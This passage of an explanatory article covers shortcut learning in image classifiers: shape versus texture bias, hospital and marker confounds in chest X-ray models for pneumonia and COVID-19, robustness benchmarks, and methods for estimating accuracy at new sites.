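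A network could come to rely more on shape, and so choose more as people do, while predicting neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex less well. These neurons favour texture over shape, and much of the brain activity that networks predict seems to reflect texture. The decline in agreement with human maps is harder to explain this way, though noisier maps from newer architectures could contribute to it.

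Behavioural tests show more mixed effects of scale. Very large-scale training gave ViT-22B its record shape bias, and networks trained on more data are better at joining fragmented contours. But most models that name silhouettes more accurately than people make different errors from them. Increasing a model's size can also push a preference past the human level. In the 2026 study by Gavrikov and colleagues, people chose a pictured object over conflicting text 67.5% of the time, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model did so 29% of the time and the largest 96.5%.

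Large general-purpose models can also miss shapes that people find easy. Lu and colleagues tested three of them on IllusionBench. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the hidden shape in 21% of the pictures, ChatGPT-4o in 15% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%, although they were prompted to look for one. All three did worse than the ResNet-50 whose training images most favoured shape, which is far smaller and was trained on far less data. Newer models have since replaced these three and may do better, but on this test the choice of training images mattered more than scale.

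## Reliability outside the training distribution

Suppose a developer must choose between two rules for separating two equally common classes of image. Rule A uses a cue, such as surface texture, that matches the label in 95% of images from the site that supplied the training data but only 60% of images from a new site. Rule B uses shape and is right 90% of the time at both sites.

| | Training site | New site |
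|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of rule A | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy of rule B | 90% | 90% |
| Images on which the rules disagree | 14% | 42% |

A scores five points higher than B on a held-out test at the training site, and a larger test there would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. At the new site, A scores 30 points lower than B. If a share π of all future images comes from the new site, A's overall accuracy is 0.95 − 0.35π, which is lower than B's 0.90 when π is greater than 1/7.

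Giving a network both cues doesn't prevent this. If the two cues fail independently, as the last row of the table assumes, they conflict in 14% of the training images, and texture indicates the correct class in 68% of those conflicts. The classifier with the fewest training errors therefore always follows texture, which is rule A. At the new site, texture indicates the correct class in only 14% of conflicts.

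### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained convolutional networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept images from a hospital network in Indiana as an external test. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

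The score was the *AUC*, the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on data from both institutions scored 0.931 on new patients from the two combined and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The network's pooled score of 0.931 is odd, because it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. In the pooled test, most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient come from different hospitals, so a network can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861.

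A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

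To test whether networks use this, the team drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the institutions varied. Each internal test set had the same split as its training set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
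| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly pneumonia was correlated with the hospital, the higher the network's internal score and the lower its external score. The network trained on balanced data had the lowest internal score and the highest external score. This is the same pattern as in the two-site example, but with real patients.

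It is less certain how much the shortcut hurt performance in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730. In the original, unbalanced data, the network trained on both institutions did better in Indiana than networks trained on the NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone, though again the intervals overlap. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 seems to reflect an inflated internal score more than a poor external one, but either way, a hospital that relied on the internal score would expect too much of the system.

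The problem remains even when a network is trained and used at one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only after looking through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed.

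### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

Many early systems for detecting COVID-19 had worse data, because their developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a system of this kind. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. They also assembled a second dataset in which the positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain.

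Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset, from Valencia, where the sources were more alike, also did well on their own data and badly on the first. Simpler networks did no better. The gap did not close when the team counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so differing definitions of "positive" don't explain it.

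Attribution maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the edges of the picture and the markers for left and right. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches the same size had as large an effect. The test used only one pair of images, but it shows that a marker irrelevant to the diagnosis can greatly change the network's output.

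The X-rays also contained real signs of disease, but the markers and borders were easier for the networks to use. An image generator trained to make negative X-rays look positive changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, along with the markers and borders.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection* also explains why an external test can miss a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could use position in either. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they had not trained on. For example, if infected patients are more often men at both hospitals, a network that partly detects sex will keep some of its score. Rule A would likewise pass an external test at any site where texture still matched 95% of the labels.

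Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers audited hundreds of models and found that changing the data made far more difference than changing the architecture, which made little. They advise that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, so that a model can't predict the label from the hospital alone.

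*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested datasets for shortcuts before any diagnostic network was trained on them. It used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, and checked whether their outputs could separate positive from negative cases. Image sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can rule out only the shortcuts it tests for. One of the three curated collections comes from the same Valencian image bank as DeGrave and colleagues' positive X-rays, which introduced shortcuts when combined with negative images from elsewhere.

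These problems have persisted beyond the first wave of pandemic systems. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help. A model trained on more images with the same confounding learns the same rule. The paper offers an automatic tool that screens large X-ray collections and selects images for a person to check.

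External scores can also be misleadingly high. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports that a network for childhood pneumonia scored 5 to 11% higher on outside images than on images from its own source. The outside set had more X-rays on which the human readers agreed, so its cases were clearer. A change in score between sites can therefore come from the labels and case difficulty as well as from the network's criterion.

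### Unusual photographs

Weather can change the distribution of images that a car's camera records. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues (2019) added simulated snow, fog, noise and blur to photographs that included street scenes. The performance of standard detectors, which locate objects as well as label them, fell to 30 to 60% of its original level.

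*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) changed the scene instead of the image quality. Its photographs use random backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints, so a network cannot rely on chairs, for example, usually standing upright in rooms. The abstract reports a 40 to 45% drop in performance compared with other benchmarks. The test combines two difficulties, because an upside-down chair lacks the usual accompanying cues and also has an unfamiliar outline, so even a network that used only shape could fail to recognize it.

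A benchmark stops being out-of-distribution when similar images enter the training data. ImageNet-C, for many years the standard test of robustness, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) shows that images with the same defects are easy to find in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. A high score on ImageNet-C may now mean only that a model was trained on images with such defects.

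They therefore invented six distortions too artificial to be common on the web, and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures of matching colour. Of the other five, one redraws the photograph in short vertical strokes, one shifts strips of it sideways and alters their colours, and one brightens and darkens alternate squares. The last two cover it with geometric shapes or with small patches of other photographs ("stickers"). Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers, each after viewing an image for 2.5 seconds.

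The table compares people with the best model overall (a large transformer from the EVA family) and with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Shifted strips | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
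| Light and dark squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

GPT-4o scored 54.1% overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Newer models have replaced both, but even these were above the average person. (Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" column combines several people.)

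EVA's overall lead comes mostly from the three distortions that cover parts of the picture or change its lighting. On the other three, it scored below the best person. It beat the average person by ten points on the vertical strokes but only about matched the average on the mosaic and the shifted strips. The mosaic is the most informative distortion here because every small tile is a picture of something else and only the larger arrangement shows the object. Human use of global shape should therefore help most on the mosaic, and EVA did worst there relative to people.

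Li and colleagues also measured error consistency (κ) between models and people, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in the plotted results but from 0 to 0.4 in the main text. They conclude that the best models match or beat people by using different strategies. That is plausible, but κ is weak evidence for it here. No two participants saw the same image, so nobody can calculate how well people agree with one another on this benchmark. The models' higher accuracy also limits κ, while mixing weak and strong distortions raises it because both people and models fail more often on the strong ones.

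The stickers offer better evidence, because some models still classify the object correctly even though the stickers hide about two-thirds of it at the lowest strength and over 90% at the highest. Li and colleagues think these models use what remains of the background. They find the results reassuring, since a model that uses many cues doesn't fail when one disappears.

Whether relying on background cues counts as robustness depends on the test. LAION-C alters the pixels of ImageNet photographs but leaves each object in its original scene, and most of the models had trained on ImageNet scenes. A classifier that recognises boats by the water around them could do well on LAION-C's sticker-covered images and fail on ObjectNet. LAION-C therefore provides good evidence that current models can cope with strange damage to an image, but little evidence of what happens when a cue loses its connection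 with the label, as rule A's cue did.

### Does a preference for shape make a network more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that stylised training raised both shape bias and resistance to most distortions, and claimed on that basis that networks with a higher shape bias are inherently more robust. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) still cites "many studies" for a link between high shape bias and robustness to out-of-distribution data.

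However, stylised training both makes texture useless for predicting the label and exposes the network to many kinds of strange-looking images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two effects by training small ResNets on edge maps, which keep contours and remove texture without adding variety. They also trained all the networks on ordinary photographs, and each reached about 87% accuracy on 20 ImageNet classes. The table gives the networks' answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy under 15 corruptions.

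| Images added to training | Shape choices | Texture choices | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

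Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape choices but left the network slightly less robust than ordinary training did. The most robust network made fewer shape choices than any other except the ordinarily trained one. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. Photographs repainted in the style of other photographs improved robustness nearly as much as those repainted in the style of paintings.

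They rank the networks by the number of shape choices. The usual ratio, in the fourth column, gives a different order, with stylised photographs first. Their conclusion still holds under that ratio, because edge maps give a high shape bias and the lowest accuracy, while the blended images give a moderate shape bias and the highest accuracy. The experiment doesn't test global shape. A network that has learned thin contours will lose accuracy when noise adds false edges or blur removes real ones, regardless of what it has learned about the arrangement of parts.

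In another experiment, the team kept the network's filters fixed and adjusted only the numbers that rescale activity between layers, using images with the corruption being tested. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. This suggests that the ordinary network already had features that survive blur but gave them too little weight. The method isn't a practical defence, because it requires knowing the corruption in advance.

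Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested whether shape bias predicts robustness across many kinds of training. They compared 48 models with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and no outside training data, because earlier comparisons had mixed designs that differ in robustness for other reasons. Shape bias did not predict accuracy on corrupted images, and it fell steadily as accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose.

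Shape bias did help predict performance on sketches, cartoons and other renditions, which lack the original textures, but the correlation was only moderate and held only among networks without adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks did best on renditions and against attacks when their shape bias was about 50%, a balance between shape and texture. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that these networks were trained in very similar ways, so the pattern may not be general. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* similarly reports that as shape bias rises, networks usually become more robust to changes of style and less robust to noise.

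These negative results concern shape bias as measured with cue-conflict images, a ratio that can rise without any gain in shape recognition. Doshi and colleagues' anagram score, which requires sensitivity to how parts are arranged, correlated more closely with accuracy on noisy images than shape bias did. Human-like use of global shape may therefore still make classifiers more robust, but raising the shape-bias ratio is a poor way to pursue that possibility.

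### When texture or colour is the better cue

A cue is safe if it still predicts the label when the images change, and shape doesn't always do so. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained one ResNet-50 on photographs mixed with contour-like images and another on photographs mixed with shuffled ones. The contour-trained network had higher average accuracy over 15 corruptions (45.6% against 41.3%) and was much better on noise, snow and frost. The shuffle-trained network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which warps the image. On blur that imitates a camera zooming, it led by 50.8% to 44.2%.

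Elastic distortion bends outlines but leaves most of the surface pattern intact. Blur is harder to explain this way because it also removes fine texture, but the medium-sized patches in the shuffled images may survive it. Qiu and colleagues add that the corrupted images may look more like the shuffled training images than like the contours. When they repeated the comparison with milder alterations of the training images, changing positions and angles again protected against blur more than changing colours did, and using both kinds of change gave the best average.

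Which cue works better also depends on the class. The team built a dataset with 64 kinds of animal and 64 kinds of manufactured object, and trained networks on either contour-like images or shuffled patches.

| Test images | Animals, contours | Animals, patches | Objects, contours | Objects, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 74% | 71% | 62% |
| Corrupted | 25% | 28% | 34% | 19% |

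For manufactured objects, contours did better than patches and degraded much less under corruption. For animals, patches did slightly better in both rows. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a cup's function fixes its shape, whereas an animal's outline varies with its pose, and a zebra without stripes is hard to tell from a horse. But a patch from a four-by-four grid may contain a whole ear or eye, so the patches also include a good deal of local shape.

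The argument is stronger for subjects with no standard outline, such as many of the medical and satellite images in the suppression tests. Making networks rely more on shape for these images would remove useful information about colour and texture. Colour still needs checking, since a different camera or tissue stain can alter it even when the disease is the same. Whether people use a cue gives some indication of how stable it is but doesn't establish its stability.

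### Testing at a new site

The most direct check is to test the network on labeled images from the place where it will be used. With 100 images from the new site, rule A would score about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 70%, which is enough to reject it. Rare conditions need more images. The 3,807 X-rays from Indiana included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the interval around the AUC of 0.815 was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

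The choice of site matters as much as the number of images. A second hospital that uses the same machines, markers and referral habits may preserve the shortcut. Testing at several dissimilar sites makes this less likely. Researchers can also test a suspected cue without a new site by altering it directly, as with the swapped markers.

#### Subgroups

A developer can learn a good deal from the original test set by dividing it. In the two-site example, the training site's texture matches the label in 95% of images and fails in 5%. Rule A scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, whereas B scores 90% on both. If accuracy within each group stays the same, accuracy at any other site is

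Σ π_g · a_g

where a_g is the accuracy on group g and π_g is that group's share of the new site's images. For rule A at the new site this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 60%, so the original test images were enough to predict the failure.

The pneumonia results show the same thing with real data. The pooled AUC of 0.931 fell to 0.805 and 0.733 when Zech and colleagues scored each institution separately, so the problem was detectable even without the Indiana X-rays.

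It is hard to know how to divide the images. Records often include the hospital, machine, department, age and sex, but usually not the texture of an animal or the sharpness of a picture. Small groups also give noisy results. A test set of 1,000 images has only 50 in which rule A's texture fails, and dividing a set by several classes and several suspected cues soon leaves groups of two or three images.

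### Estimating error without labels

Labels are often too expensive or arrive too late, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. One method is to train a network twice, with different random seeds, and measure how often the two copies disagree. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang et al., 2021) found that on new images from the same source as the training images, the disagreement rate is close to the networks' error rate.

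They also proved when the two should be equal. Take a task with two classes, and suppose that a fraction q of all possible copies label an image "cat". The copies are *calibrated* as a group if, among images with the same q, a fraction q really are cats. A randomly chosen copy is then wrong with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

where the first term covers answers of "cat" for other animals and the second covers cats that the copy misses. Two randomly chosen copies disagree with probability 2q(1 − q) as well, since one must answer "cat" and the other not. At q = 0.9, both are 18%.

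Calibration tends to fail on out-of-distribution images. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 to study underspecification, and the copies gave different labels to 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. Their error rate on ObjectNet was about 74%, so disagreement was a sign of errors but greatly underestimated how common they were.

Christina Baek and colleagues (2022) proposed a correction in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. For many kinds of shift, networks' accuracies on new data lie close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the original data:

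Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. Fitting a and b normally requires labels from the new source. Baek and colleagues found that where this line exists, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with one another follow nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. Suppose that a = 1 and that agreement falls from 90% to 70%. Then b is about −0.76, and a network with an original accuracy of 95% should score about 81% on the new images.

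#### Why a shared shortcut defeats the estimate

Suppose that every copy of a network follows rule A's texture, except on a random 5% of images that differs from copy to copy. The copies are calibrated at the training site because, when the texture indicates "cat", 95% of them output "cat" and 95% of the images are cats. There, two copies disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of images, and each copy's error rate is also 9.5%.

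At the new site the texture matches only 60% of labels. The copies follow it as closely as before, so they still disagree with each other on 9.5% of images, but their error rate is now 41%.

| | Training site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between copies | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Actual error | 9.5% | 41% |

Baek and colleagues' line doesn't help here. Agreement is 90.5% at both sites, and copies that departed from the texture more or less often would also agree at the same rate at both sites. The points for agreement would therefore lie exactly on a line that predicts no loss of accuracy, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the problem.

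The example is extreme, but its main assumption is realistic. Networks trained on the same photographs make very similar errors, even when their architectures differ, so adding a second architecture to the comparison may not help. Disagreement measures the part of the error that varies with the random seed, so a shortcut that every copy learns from the data contributes almost nothing to disagreement.

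Comparing networks that use different cues is more informative. Rules A and B disagree on 14% of images at the training site and 42% at the new one, and this rise is detectable without labels. Finding out which rule has failed requires labeling some of the disputed images, but a small sample is enough. Of 50 disputed images at the new site, rule A would be right on about seven.
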